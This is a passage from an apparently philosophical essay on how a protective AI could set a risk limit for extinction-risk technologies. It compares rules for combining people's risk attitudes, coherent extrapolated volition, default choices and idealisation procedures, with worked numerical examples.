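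Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, asks whether society should become more cautious whenever its members do. This seems like a minimal requirement for a protective AI that takes its risk tolerance from people. He assumes that people and society all maximise expected utility. He then proves that a rule can satisfy both this requirement and ex ante Pareto only if society's choices always match those of one particular person, as long as people's rankings of riskless outcomes stay the same. To meet both conditions, the AI would have to pick one person and copy their risk attitude.

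The proof relies on Harsanyi's theorem. Under ex ante Pareto, society must add up people's utilities, so a change in their risk attitudes also changes how society ranks outcomes that involve no risk. For example, suppose a policy would certainly give one person 100 units of goods and another person nothing. The alternative is a gamble with an even chance that both get 49 or both get 36. If utility equals the amount of goods, the certain policy is worth 100 and the gamble 85, so society refuses the gamble. If both people become more cautious and their utility becomes the square root of the amount, the certain policy is worth 10 and the gamble 13, so society accepts the gamble because it spreads the goods more evenly.

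Hayashi suggests two ways to avoid copying one person's risk attitude. One is to let risk attitudes affect how society ranks certain outcomes, which is similar to what Cibinel considers. The other is to stop treating risk attitudes as tastes for which people are responsible. That would weaken the case for ex ante Pareto, and the AI could then choose B for Ann and Ben. But it would also make it harder to explain why the AI should ask people about their risk attitudes at all.

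### When everyone shares the same fate

These results matter less for decisions about extinction than for most others. The difficulty with Ann and Ben arises because they disagree about which outcome is better. In state 1, Ann prefers B's outcome and Ben prefers A's. Such disagreement can't arise if everyone ranks the flourishing world above the restricted world and the restricted world above extinction. Everyone, cautious or venturesome, will then prefer a policy that leads to a better outcome in every state.

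The exception is narrow, because few policies affect everyone in the same way. Banning a technology, for example, would close some people's laboratories and leave others waiting for a cure. Hayashi's result holds as long as people consume at least one good privately, even if everything else is shared. Extinction raises another problem because it determines whether future people will exist. Mogensen argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that no known way of combining people's interests both respects their risk attitudes when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it varies.

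Still, a protective AI that considered only the people alive today, and only their shared risk of extinction, could satisfy both ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance. But the two conditions would do little to narrow its choice of risk limit, because any limit between those the most and least cautious people want would satisfy both.

### Adopting people's average attitude

Dietrich (2022), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, proposes a more specific rule. He thinks a person's utility, as economists measure it, combines how well off they are with how they feel about risks to their welfare. He argues that Harsanyi's theorem implicitly assumes that society is neutral about risks to welfare, which overrides people's actual attitudes.

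Under Dietrich's rule, which he calls risk-impartial utilitarianism, society ranks certain outcomes by total welfare and treats risks to that total according to people's average attitude. A number ρ represents each person's attitude. It is zero for someone who is neutral, negative for someone cautious and positive for someone venturesome. The utility of a welfare level w is

(e^(ρw) − 1)/ρ,

or simply w if ρ is zero. The AI would average everyone's ρ and apply the result to total welfare.

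Dietrich shows that society would then maximise expected utility and have a stable risk attitude equal to the average of its members' attitudes. He doesn't claim that his rule satisfies ex ante Pareto, and the example of Ann and Ben shows why it can't. If Ann has a ρ of −0.2 and Ben has a ρ of 0.2, Ann regards B as worth about 3.8 for certain, less than the 4 she gets from A, and Ben regards A as worth about 7.2, more than the 6 he gets from B. Both still prefer A. But their average ρ is zero, so the AI maximises expected total welfare and chooses B.

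The rule also has a strange result when everyone faces extinction together. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 100 in the flourishing world, 98.5 in the restricted world and 0 if they die. Each has a ρ of −0.01 and so would accept a risk of up to 0.88%. But the AI applies the same ρ to their total welfare of 1,000, 985 or 0, so its limit is about 0.0007%. It would forbid a technology with a 0.5% risk even though all ten want it. With eight billion people, the limit would be practically zero. The AI could avoid this by applying the average attitude to average instead of total welfare, which would bring the limit back to 0.88%.

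### Means, medians and minimums

Dietrich's ρ measures the curvature of utility, so it doesn't describe people like Dora, who follow Buchak's theory, but the AI could average their attitudes in a similar way. Suppose three people all value the restricted world at 98.5 and have risk functions of the form r(p) = p^k, where a higher k means more caution. One person is risk neutral (k = 1), Dora has k = 2, and the third person has k = 6. Their risk limits are 1.5%, 0.75% and 0.25%, respectively.

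| How the AI combines them | Risk limit | 0.3% risk | 0.6% risk | 0.8% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three limits | 0.83% | permit | permit | permit |
| Median limit | 0.75% | permit | permit | forbid |
| Limit for the average k, which is 3 | 0.50% | permit | forbid | forbid |
| Lowest limit | 0.25% | forbid | forbid | forbid |

The highest limit in the table is more than three times the lowest, even though the people and their attitudes are the same in every row.

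The mean limit is higher than the limit for the average k because it ignores how strongly each person objects to extra risk. When the risk rises by a tenth of a percentage point, permitting the technology becomes about 0.1 points less valuable to the risk-neutral person and about 0.6 points less valuable to the most cautious one. Averaging k takes this into account. The limit is also about 0.50% if the AI instead adds up the value each of the three people places on permission, much as it would add up utilities under Harsanyi's theorem.

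However, nothing in Buchak's theory favors averaging k over averaging 1/k, which measures boldness instead of caution. The average of 1/k corresponds to a limit of 0.84%, almost the same as the mean of the three limits. So an instruction to adopt people's average risk attitude doesn't determine which limit an AI should use until someone decides how to measure attitudes.

Extreme views also affect the rules very differently. If the most cautious person's k rises from 6 to 60, their own limit falls to 0.025%. The median stays at 0.75% and the mean falls only from 0.83% to 0.76%, but the limit for the average k drops from 0.50% to 0.07%. The mean is more sensitive to people who accept high risks. Adding a fourth person who would accept a 10% risk to the original three raises the mean from 0.83% to about 3.1%, which is more than any of the three would accept.

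Using the median limit works like a majority vote. At least half of the people agree with whatever the AI decides about a technology, but how strongly the others object makes no difference. Using the lowest limit protects everyone from risks greater than they would accept. But among billions of people, someone will probably want a limit very close to zero, and everyone else would have to live under that person's preferred restrictions.

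The AI could ask the three people which of the four rules they want. But if each chooses the rule whose result is closest to their own limit, the risk-neutral person will choose the mean, Dora the median, and the most cautious person the minimum.

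## What the AI should do where people still disagree

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI acts where people's extrapolated volitions agree and leaves everything else alone, rather than trying to combine their conflicting wishes. If Ana, Ben and Chloe still want risk limits of 0.1%, 1.5% and 10% after all their extra thought, the AI would do only what all three want.

### Pizza toppings and paperclips

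In Arbital's example, the AI should leave the choice of pizza toppings to each person, but nearly everyone would want it to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips. If extrapolation produced no agreement even about the paperclips, the builders should suspect that they had defined volition badly.

This works for pizza toppings because one person's choice doesn't change what another person eats. But an AI that could stop a technology with a 3% risk of extinction settles on a level of risk whether it acts or not. If it stays out of the matter, it in effect adopts Chloe's limit for everyone, as an AI restricted to first aid did.

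Arbital also suggests a way to choose things that people have to share. If two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind, you should look for a kind they both like. Failing that, you look for one that one person likes and the other is lukewarm about, and flip a coin or do something similar to decide who wins. The AI could likewise look for an option everyone likes, such as a safer version of the technology. If there isn't one, a coin flip is much less attractive than it is with juice, because the loser may have to live with a risk of extinction. If ten technologies each carry a 3% risk of extinction and five of them win the toss, the total risk is about 14%.

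Yudkowsky also wanted CEV to "leave options open" where humanity's course isn't yet predictable. That seems to favour a ban, since people can lift a ban later but can't undo extinction. Suppose Ben thinks permanently banning a technology with a 1% risk would mean losing 1.5 points out of 100, while a ten-year pause would mean losing only 0.2. He would permit the technology rather than ban it permanently, but he would rather wait if the AI could use those ten years to make it safe.

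However, waiting helps only if something changes. Yudkowsky was writing about decisions that humanity hasn't made yet, whereas Ana and Chloe have made theirs and disagree. If nothing new turns up in ten years, they will disagree about the next ten too, and repeated pauses would amount to the permanent ban that Chloe rejects.

### When objections count for more than requests

Agreement in CEV is a matter of degree. Yudkowsky says that a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. According to Arbital, a small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals would probably prevail in this way, because most other people would gain little from the cruelty.

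Yudkowsky added that it should be easier to block agreement than to create it. The AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes'" and listen carefully for "no". He was thinking mainly of advice from people's very distant future selves. Suppose those selves have an 80% chance of placing an enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. He doesn't think this justifies filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If the AI misunderstands a warning, people usually lose one option, while a misunderstood instruction could commit them to a future they don't want.

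With a hazardous technology, it isn't clear which side is objecting, because Ana can object to the technology and Chloe can object to a ban. If the AI forbids technologies unless people agree to permit them, Ana can block permission and the limit is 0.1%. If it permits technologies unless people agree to forbid them, Chloe can block the ban and the limit is 10%. Changing the default therefore changes the limit by a factor of a hundred, even though the three people and the rule about objections stay the same.

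The AI could reduce this effect by measuring how strongly people object. At a 3% risk, permission is worth 97 to everyone. Compared with a ban, Ana loses 2.9 points, Ben loses 1.5 and Chloe gains 7. Suppose the AI departs from the default only if the total gains are at least some multiple of the total losses:

| Gains needed to depart from the default | Risk limit if bans are the default | Risk limit if permission is the default |
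|---|---|---|
| Equal to the losses | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Twice the losses | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| Ten times the losses | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Any loss blocks the change | 0.1% | 10% |

The default matters unless objections and requests count equally. If objections count double, neither side can get its way on the technology with a 3% risk. Permission fails because the 7 points gained are less than twice the 4.4 lost, and a ban fails because the 4.4 points it saves are less than twice the 7 it gives up. The programmers' choice of default would then decide whether the technology is allowed.

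### Looking for a neutral default

It's hard to find a default that doesn't favour one side. Keeping things as they are doesn't settle the matter, because at present the technology doesn't exist but people are free to invent it. Yudkowsky thought that preventing something should generally take less agreement than steering humanity toward something specific, and on a natural reading this makes bans easier to justify than most things the AI might do. But a worldwide ban lasting decades requires inspections and force, so Chloe could reasonably call it a specific future that the AI is imposing on her.

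The default also affects any bargain people might strike. If bans are the default, Ana can wait, while Chloe has to offer her something in exchange for permission. If permission is the default, their positions are reversed.

Arbital discusses an extreme case of this that Thomas Cederborg pointed out. Suppose people negotiate over the future, and if the talks fail, the AI gives complete power to someone chosen at random. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be a hundred times as bad as heaven would be good. The 1% chance of hell then cancels out the 99% chance of heaven, so everyone else would give up nearly everything to avoid the random draw. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the draw as a starting point. People who disagree about risk would also gain bargaining power from a default that the other side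 dreads, even though they aren't trying to hurt anyone.

In the same 2004 paper, Yudkowsky removed the rules about objections from the initial dynamic, the first version of the extrapolation. He had come to see them as possible features of a good place to live, which people could add later. He worried that they would make it too hard to move away from whatever the programmers wrote first. A rule that requires compromise is especially hard to remove, because people would have to compromise on how to remove it. If the default were to ban things and Ana could veto any change to it, her limit might last forever even if nearly everyone else came to think it was a mistake.

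He allowed that the rules might return if they didn't cause this kind of inertia. But without them, CEV has no settled procedure for deciding on a technology that half of humanity would permit and half would forbid. The extrapolated people might choose a procedure themselves, although Ana and Chloe can each see which default would give her the limit she wants.

### Leaning toward caution

The AI might instead be cautious whenever it doesn't know how much risk people would accept. Buchak defends a similar principle for choosing on someone else's behalf. As Mogensen reports it, you should use the other person's risk attitude if you know it, and otherwise assume they have "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason".

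In an earlier version of his paper, Mogensen describes Buchak's example of an acquaintance whose injury might be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would completely cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave moderate pain from a spasm and mild pain from a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks that if you don't know how the person feels about risk, you should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. If you used heat and they ended up in intense pain, they could fairly complain that you had taken a gamble they would have refused.

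She thinks attitudes to risk differ from other tastes. If most people like chocolate ice cream, that is a reason to buy chocolate for someone you hardly know. But if most people would take a certain risk and a sizable minority wouldn't, she thinks you shouldn't take it on a stranger's behalf. She applies the same reasoning to future generations, whose attitudes to risk nobody knows, and concludes that climate policy should be very cautious.

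Buchak suggests, as a rough guide, that a reasonable person can care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. Such a person gives a 50% chance of a benefit a weight of one sixth. If the risk function is a simple power of the probability, the exponent is about 2.6. Someone this cautious who values the restricted world at 98.5 would then accept a risk of 0.58% instead of 1.5%.

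Adopting this attitude on everyone's behalf would lower all three limits. Ana's would fall from 0.1% to about 0.04%, and Chloe's from 10% to about 4%. Chloe's would still be a hundred times Ana's, because they disagree about how good the restricted world is, and the principle only covers attitudes to risk.

The principle is also meant for cases where the AI doesn't know a person's attitude to risk, which isn't its main problem once it has extrapolated everyone. If it knows that Ben is risk-neutral and Dora gives bad outcomes extra weight, then under the principle it should use Ben's attitude for Ben and Dora's for Dora. The default would be useful for people whose extrapolations have a lot of spread, and for people who haven't been born.

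Pettigrew accepts part of Buchak's view but thinks the default is too strong. He doesn't think an acquaintance could blame you for taking a risk on their behalf if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that they would refuse it. He would give cautious attitudes more weight than their numbers or probability suggest, without letting them decide everything. In his example, eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. Five would go on and three would turn back, and he thinks the leader should turn back.

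The three people from the previous section who value the restricted world at 98.5 want limits of 1.5%, 0.75% and 0.25%. Averaging their risk functions equally gives a limit of about 0.50%. Giving the second person twice the first person's weight, and the most cautious person three times the first person's weight, lowers the limit to 0.39%. Pettigrew doesn't specify how large the extra weights should be, so someone would still have to choose them.

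### When caution favours extinction

Caution can favour extinction when survival might turn out worse, as in the earlier example with a 30% chance of a miserable future. It can do so even when the terrible future is less likely than that. Suppose humanity's survival brings a 90% chance of a good world, worth 20, and a 10% chance of a terrible one, worth −100, while extinction counts as 0. The expected utility of survival is

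0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−100) = 8,

so an expected-utility maximiser wants humanity to survive. For Dora, whose risk function is r(p) = p², survival is worth

−100 + 0.9² × 120 = −2.8,

so she would choose extinction. Anyone whose exponent is above about 1.7 would agree with her, which includes people well within Buchak's bounds of reasonableness.

Oddly, Dora would still ban a technology that added a 1% chance of painless extinction to this future. The added chance would lower the future's value from −2.8 to about −2.9, because it takes away more from the likely good world than from the unlikely terrible one. She would prefer a chance of extinction to none only if it were above about 84%. So this example doesn't show that a cautious AI would welcome small risks of extinction.

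Pettigrew reaches that stronger conclusion with a model in which the best future is much less likely. The most probable future is mediocre. There is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion very happy years and a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion miserable ones, and the misery is as bad as the happiness is good. Expected utility therefore gives the happy future a hundred times as much weight as the miserable one. But with a risk function of p to the power of 1.5, which is less cautious than Dora's, the miserable future gets about five times as much weight as the happy one. By their own standards, a person with this attitude to risk would do better to support a charity working for a peaceful end to humanity than one working to prevent extinction.

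He then argues that even people who aren't cautious should accept this conclusion. A choice about humanity's future affects many cautious people, and he thinks morality requires us to give their attitudes extra weight. He doesn't recommend extinction. According to Mogensen, he takes the argument as a reason to doubt combining a theory of value with a theory of choice and accepting whatever they imply.

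The result depends on what makes a future good. If art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, and nothing comparable made the miserable one worse, the person with an exponent of 1.5 would want humanity to survive. At an exponent of 1.6, even eight times the value wouldn't be enough.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reject the argument on three grounds. First, they dispute that we need to consider other people's risk attitudes at all. Second, they argue that a version of the non-identity problem undermines the case for considering future people's risk attitudes. The general problem is that our choices affect who will be born, so a person with a hard but worthwhile life can't easily complain about a policy without which they would never have existed. Third, they argue that we shouldn't work toward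 extinction even if a lot of caution is justified.

Pettigrew's argument is less of a threat to an AI that uses CEV than to one that takes its risk attitude from people but its values from utilitarianism. Extrapolated people could object to extinction for reasons unrelated to total happiness, such as loyalty to past generations. But if Dora did rate the possible futures as in the first example, full information wouldn't necessarily change her mind, and an AI that used her risk attitude would have to take her preference seriously.

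### Whose risk the AI should be cautious about

Mogensen mainly objects that respect for people's risk attitudes doesn't support the kind of caution Pettigrew's argument needs. The AI could add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and be cautious about the total, as Pettigrew does, or it could evaluate each gamble for each person, using that person's own risk attitude, and then add up the results.

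These methods can give different answers. In Mogensen's example, two people as cautious as Dora each have a welfare of 5. A coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other nothing. The total is certain to rise from 10 to 11, so an AI that is cautious about the total flips the coin. But each person values the flip at only 2.75 and would rather keep the 5.

The two methods can also disagree about a protective AI's decisions. Suppose that if a technology is banned, 2% of people will certainly die young from a disease it would have cured, and nobody knows who. Permitting it carries a 1.5% chance of killing everyone. People who care only about their own survival should all prefer permission, however cautious they are, because it gives each of them a 98.5% chance of living instead of 98%. But an AI with Dora's caution about the total would value permission at 97.0 and the ban at 98, so it would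 ban the technology even though all of these people wanted it permitted.

Mogensen thinks that if we defer to people's risk attitudes out of respect for them, we can't choose what none of them wants. In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew replies that only the choice of risk function has to be justifiable to the people affected. Morality might determine how good each outcome is but leave them a say in how cautious to be. Mogensen answers that someone who cares only about good outcomes has no reason to give them that say. The reason must come from respect, and he finds it implausible that respecting people would mean deferring to their risk attitudes but not to a preference they all share.

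This seems right to me as a point about respect, but going person by person creates a serious problem when the choice affects who will exist.

The method requires a welfare level for each person in every possible outcome, but someone who is never born has none. Some philosophers would count theirs as zero, but Mogensen finds this incredible because he doesn't think a non-existent person can have a welfare level any more than logic can have a temperature.

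The AI could avoid the difficulty by considering only people who are certain to exist. In that case, as Mogensen says, respect for risk attitudes has little bearing on the long-run future.

It could also group the possible outcomes by who exists in them, apply people's caution within each group, and then apply caution again across the groups. Mogensen shows that this goes wrong in a case he owes to Timothy Luke Williamson. There are three equally likely states, and everyone is as cautious as Dora:

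| Welfare of each person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea, under either gamble | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok, under either gamble | never born | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba, under gamble G | 0 | 0 | never born |
| Csaba, under gamble H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

H differs from G only in state 3, where Csaba has a life worth living under H but never exists under G. Yet the rule values H at 4.56 and G at 6.67. Under H, the same three people exist in states 2 and 3, so the rule treats those states as a single gamble. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or nothing, which is worth only 2.5 to each. Under G, the rule handles the two states separately and counts a total of 10 in each.

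Buchak's default therefore gives a protective AI little help with extinction. The default should matter most for future people, because their attitudes are unknown, but the person-by-person method breaks down for them because their existence depends on what the AI decides. The method works for the living, who exist whatever the AI decides, but the AI can extrapolate their attitudes and so has less need of a default.

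### Separate regions with separate limits

If no single limit suits everyone, the AI could divide the world into regions and let people live under the limit they prefer. Ana could move to a region that forbids anything above a 0.1% risk, and Chloe to one that allows up to 10%. This would work well for dangers that don't spread beyond a region, such as a dam that might flood one valley or an experimental drug that harms only those who take it. The default limit would also matter less, because people who disliked their region's rules could leave.

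Letting each region set its own risk limit fails for the dangers that a protective AI exists to prevent, because dangers such as an escaped pathogen can spread across borders. If ten regions each set a limit of 10%, and each permits a different technology with an independent 3% risk of human extinction, every region stays well below its limit. But the total risk is about 26%, and everyone faces it, including people in regions that banned all ten technologies.

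The AI could let regions set their own rules for local dangers and apply one limit to any risk that crosses a border. But extinction would affect every region, so Ana and Chloe would still be arguing about what that one limit should be. Benefits cross borders too. If Chloe's region discovers a vaccine, Ana's region will probably want it, and Chloe could complain that the cautious regions benefit from risks they refuse to share.

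If separate groups had no way to rewrite the rules for how they affect one another, regions would also raise the problem that Yudkowsky saw in starting with individual volition. The programmers would have to get those rules right the first time, including where the borders run and what counts as a danger to the neighbours. Children would also grow up under a limit that their parents chose for them. Yudkowsky suspected that most people's extrapolated volitions would accept that people can sometimes affect each other without consent.

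## How the choice of procedure changes the answer

The examples so far assume that Ana, Ben and Chloe each have one considered risk limit, which the AI only has to find. But CEV is only one idealising procedure, a method that replaces people's present preferences with the ones they would have under better conditions. If two reasonable procedures would give Ana different limits, whoever chooses the procedure partly chooses her limit.

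### Advisers, deliberators and simulated people

Philosophers were idealising people long before anyone proposed using an AI to do it. In Peter Railton's 1986 example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. Railton identifies a person's good with what they would want for their actual self if they had full and vivid information and reasoned without mistakes.

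The adviser may want something different for the real person than for herself. Michael Smith uses the example of a squash player who has just lost badly and wants to hit his opponent. A perfectly calm version of him would walk over and shake hands. But the real player would lose his temper if he got that close, so the calm version would advise him to leave. Similarly, an adviser who had no fear of new technology might still recommend a strict limit for Dora, who would lie awake worrying under a looser one.

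In David Lewis's theory, something is a value if people would want to want it after imagining it as fully as possible. If imagining extinction fills Dora with dread, his test depends on whether she would want to keep that dread.

Advisers like these would correct Dora's probabilities. They would change her risk function only if giving extra weight to bad outcomes is a mistake. Smith expects fully rational people to converge on the same desires, so he would have to say that either Dora or the risk-neutral Ben isn't fully rational yet. Railton's theory lets each of them keep their own attitude to risk. CEV could change their attitudes more, because it also imagines people growing up together.

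Humanity could deliberate for real instead of simulating anyone. Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested a "long reflection", in which people first make the world safe and then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what to do with the future. People could watch this happen and object to it, which they couldn't easily do with a simulation. But it is slow, and a catastrophe could happen in the meantime. Even if the chance of catastrophe were 0.01% a year, the total risk over a thousand years of deliberation would be 9.5%. The people who finally gave the answer would also have spent their whole lives in an unusually safe world.

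In 2012, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed something closer to the opposite, in which a simulated person in a comfortable place has an extremely powerful computer and as much time as they like to work out what they value. They could study, consult copies of themselves and eventually simulate everyone else to ask their opinion. Nobody would have to run this simulation, because the AI would only need to estimate how it would end. But nothing can hurt the simulated person, and they never face a deadline. After a million years like that, they might have forgotten what it is like to need a vaccine, or might not see why anyone would risk extinction to get one ten years sooner.

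### Reflecting with a language model

Nobody can run any of the simulated procedures yet, but researchers have begun using language models to help people reflect. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes dialogues in which a language model helps people work out, over several rounds, how they want an AI agent to behave. The design assumes that people often form their preferences while reflecting rather than beforehand. If people form their attitudes to risk this way, a different dialogue might have given the same person a different attitude.

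In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people reflected on a policy alone before discussing it in a group. Some reflected with an AI that questioned them, and others did a static exercise. One participant supported work requirements for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. When the AI asked how the rule would work in practice, the participant realised that this support rested on abstract arguments. People who had used the AI were also more likely to say they had looked for outside information, which the AI was designed to encourage.

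Even a fairly small change in the procedure affected what people went on to learn. With a hazardous technology, it could matter a great deal whether the AI's questions led someone to read about laboratory accidents or about untreated diseases.

The experimenters measured opinions on a seven-point scale and recorded how far people moved during private reflection, during the discussion and overall. Separating these stages would help in designing an extrapolation. But the size of a change doesn't show its direction, since a move from 2 to 4 counts the same as a move from 4 to 2. It also doesn't show whether the new opinion is better. *Position* points out that people can already check accuracy and competence against outside facts but have no such check on what CEV would produce. Experimenters could test whether reflection makes people better at estimating accident rates, but not whether 0.5%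 is the right limit.

### Whose volitions to extrapolate

Arbital recommends that the extrapolation base, the set of people whose volitions the AI extrapolates, be everyone now alive. The reasons are partly political. Living people can object to a project that ignores them, and rival groups might agree on a rule as simple as "everyone alive." The dead can't object, and the extrapolation should reveal whether the living would want to count them or animals. Small children and uncontacted tribes can't object either, but Arbital includes them because they will live in the resulting future and it would be unkind to leave them out.

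A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that this line is so obvious. A rich person might prefer to weight people by their present influence, and a parent of many children might want to include future generations. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

Each choice could change the risk limit. In Jones's model, rich people have less to gain from growth than poor people, so weighting by wealth would probably make the limit stricter. Counting only the people who build the AI might make it looser, if Growiec and Prettner are right that these builders are unusually willing to gamble. An infant has hardly any attitude to extinction for the AI to extrapolate, so the wishes of its grown-up version would depend mostly on the upbringing that the AI simulated.

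In Arbital's proposal, the AI would first extrapolate everyone, then separately extrapolate the project's contributors, who could accept or reject the first result but not edit it. If they rejected it, the AI would try again after removing the parts of people's volitions that would disregard others if given unchecked power. If they rejected that too, the AI would shut down. The contributors are supposed to reject only horrible results. Contributors who favoured 5% therefore couldn't raise a limit of 0.5%, though they could reject a limit of 40%.

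Including future people creates a problem even if the AI could work out what they would want, because its decision can affect what they want. Suppose people who grow up with a dangerous technology get used to it and would accept a risk of up to 3%, while people who grow up under a ban would accept only 0.5%. If the technology carries a 1% risk, the next generation will approve whether the AI forbids it or permits it and humanity survives, so asking them can't settle which generation there should be.

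### How far to extrapolate, and in whose company

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with tiny mirror-like machines that perform computations he can't explain to the original Joe, and he says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The original Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has found something precious or gone astray. The voter whose very distant self would accept a 20% risk of extinction is in the same position.

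Stopping earlier avoids some of this strangeness, but it's hard to say when to stop. Suppose the voter wants a limit of 1.5% after a year of reflection, 0.4% after fifty years and 6% after a thousand. If her answers eventually stopped changing, the AI could use the limit she settled on. Otherwise, the limit would depend on when the programmers chose to stop. Carlsmith considers letting ten copies of himself think for a thousand years, then wonders why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, or a billion years.

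A comment on Carlsmith's essay, apparently by Christiano, suggests taking small steps and having each idealised self approve the next. Early steps, such as removing the threat of extinction so that people can think in peace, might be fairly easy to accept. The commenter concedes that even these steps depend on values, because a person has conflicting desires and an early step can change the balance between them. For example, if the process began by making Dora feel safe, her more cautious side might have less influence over every later step.

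If the simulated people reflect together, the AI also has to simulate how they argue. One community might leave dangerous decisions to its elders, another might vote, and a third might add up costs and benefits. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal for an AI to discover, and holds that people's moralities are particular to their cultures. If so, there may be no neutral way to simulate everyone growing up together, and the customs the AI simulated could affect how much risk people accepted.

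### Statistics, experience and the fear of death

Dora could learn about a 1% risk by reading the number or by living through many simulated futures. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people who read the odds of a gamble tended to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while people who learned the odds by trying the gamble tended to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were. One reason is that a small sample often contains no rare events. Someone who sees fifteen outcomes of a gamble with a 1% chance of disaster has an 86% chance of never seeing one. The AI could avoid this problem by showing Dora a thousand futures, ten of which end in extinction.

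The AI would still have to decide how vividly to present the possible outcomes to Dora. Carlsmith gives the example of Denny, who knows that a donation would save several lives but is inclined to spend the money on a piano. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would want to donate. Vivid experience might likewise show Dora what a number leaves out. But if she spends an hour in a dying world and an hour in a flourishing one, she gives them equal attention although the flourishing one is 99 times as likely. If she spends 99 hours in the flourishing world, the dying one may make little impression on her. She might also need to meet the people whose illnesses a ban would leave untreated.

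The procedure could also change how Dora feels about dying. A simulated person who can't die may not fear death, and some people would choose to lose the fear if they could. Suppose Ben rates extinction at 0, the restricted world at 98.5 and the flourishing world at 100, but would rate extinction at 60 if he weren't afraid of death. He would still think extinction much worse than the restricted world, but the flourishing world would be only 40 points better than extinction, so his limit would rise from 1.5% to 1.5/40, or 3.75%.

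Carlsmith asks why idealisation should take place in "a cool hour, instead of a hot one". Fear makes people exaggerate some dangers, but someone who doesn't mind dying may be overlooking a good reason for caution. An ideal-adviser theory offers a partial answer, since an adviser without fear could still take the real Ben's fear into account, but she would have to decide how much weight to give it.

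### Extrapolating first or combining first

The order of the steps can also change the limit. Take the three people who value the restricted world at 98.5 and have risk functions r(p) = p^k, with k equal to 1, 2 and 6. Suppose that reflection has only two stable end points. Anyone who starts with k below 2.5 finds averages more and more convincing and ends up at k = 1, while anyone who starts above 2.5 comes to care more about guarantees and ends up at k = 6.

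If the AI extrapolates each person first, they end up at 1, 1 and 6. The average k is 2.67, which gives a limit of 0.57%. If the AI averages their present attitudes first, it gets a k of 3. That is above 2.5, so reflection takes it to 6 and the limit is 0.25%. Other ways of combining people's attitudes give different results:

| How the AI combines them | Extrapolate, then combine | Combine, then extrapolate |
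|---|---|---|
| Average k | 0.57% | 0.25% |
| Average 1/k | 1.09% | 1.5% |
| Median person | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Most cautious person | 0.25% | 0.25% |

Combining first makes the limit stricter if the AI averages k, which measures caution, and looser if it averages 1/k, which measures boldness. The order makes no difference if the AI uses the median or the most cautious person, because reflection in this example never reverses which of two people is more cautious. The order could matter if people swapped sides after hearing each other's arguments, as many did in the Osnabrück experiment.

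Averaging first also makes the result sensitive to where the dividing line falls. If the line were at 3.1 instead of 2.5, the average k of 3 would end up at 1, and the limit would rise from 0.25% to 1.5%. Extrapolating each person first would still give 0.57%.

The post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues for finding what people have in common before extrapolating. Marxists, libertarians and fundamentalist Christians mostly treat the people around them in similar ways. They differ much more about how they would redesign the universe, and extrapolation would give these distant ideals more influence. One commenter objects that social pressure makes people behave alike without giving them the same values. Another expects extrapolation to make agreement easier, since people have cooperated more and more over history.

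Most people might agree about seat belts and smoke alarms, but the AI may learn little from that agreement about whether they would accept a single 1% risk of extinction. Thoma's argument about repeated gambles suggests that people with quite different risk attitudes should often make the same choices about small risks.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

David Sobel and Connie Rosati criticised ideal-adviser theories in the mid-1990s. To compare two lives, an adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside, and Sobel doubts that one person could know this about every life at once. What some lives are like depends on not knowing about others. A person born in the restricted world might be content there, but an adviser who had also lived in the flourishing world might find the same life stifling. She could forget each life before starting the next, but she would still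 have to recall them all fairly at the end. Whether she rates the restricted world 98.5 or 90 may depend on which life she remembers best.

Rosati argues that a person who could take in so much information would need very different abilities, and perhaps a different character. It isn't clear why that person's opinion should have authority over the original person's.

Sobel also worries that the adviser might see an ordinary life much as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that her real self would be better off dead. It would be dangerous for a protective AI to follow such an adviser. Suppose she rates the restricted world, where people stay much as they are, at only 20, and a flourishing world, where they could become like her, at 100. She would then accept up to an 80% risk of extinction to reach the flourishing world.

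A commenter on Arbital's page suggests giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the real person could acquire with enough time and resources. The adviser would then see her real self as misinformed but not hopeless. This would probably rule out the 80% limit, though someone would have to decide how much time is enough.

The adviser might not need full information, since she only has to judge a few possible worlds. But someone would have to decide which facts about those worlds were relevant, and their relevance depends partly on what she would care about once she knew them. For example, a detail about how children play in the restricted world might seem trivial until she heard it.

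### Why idealise people at all

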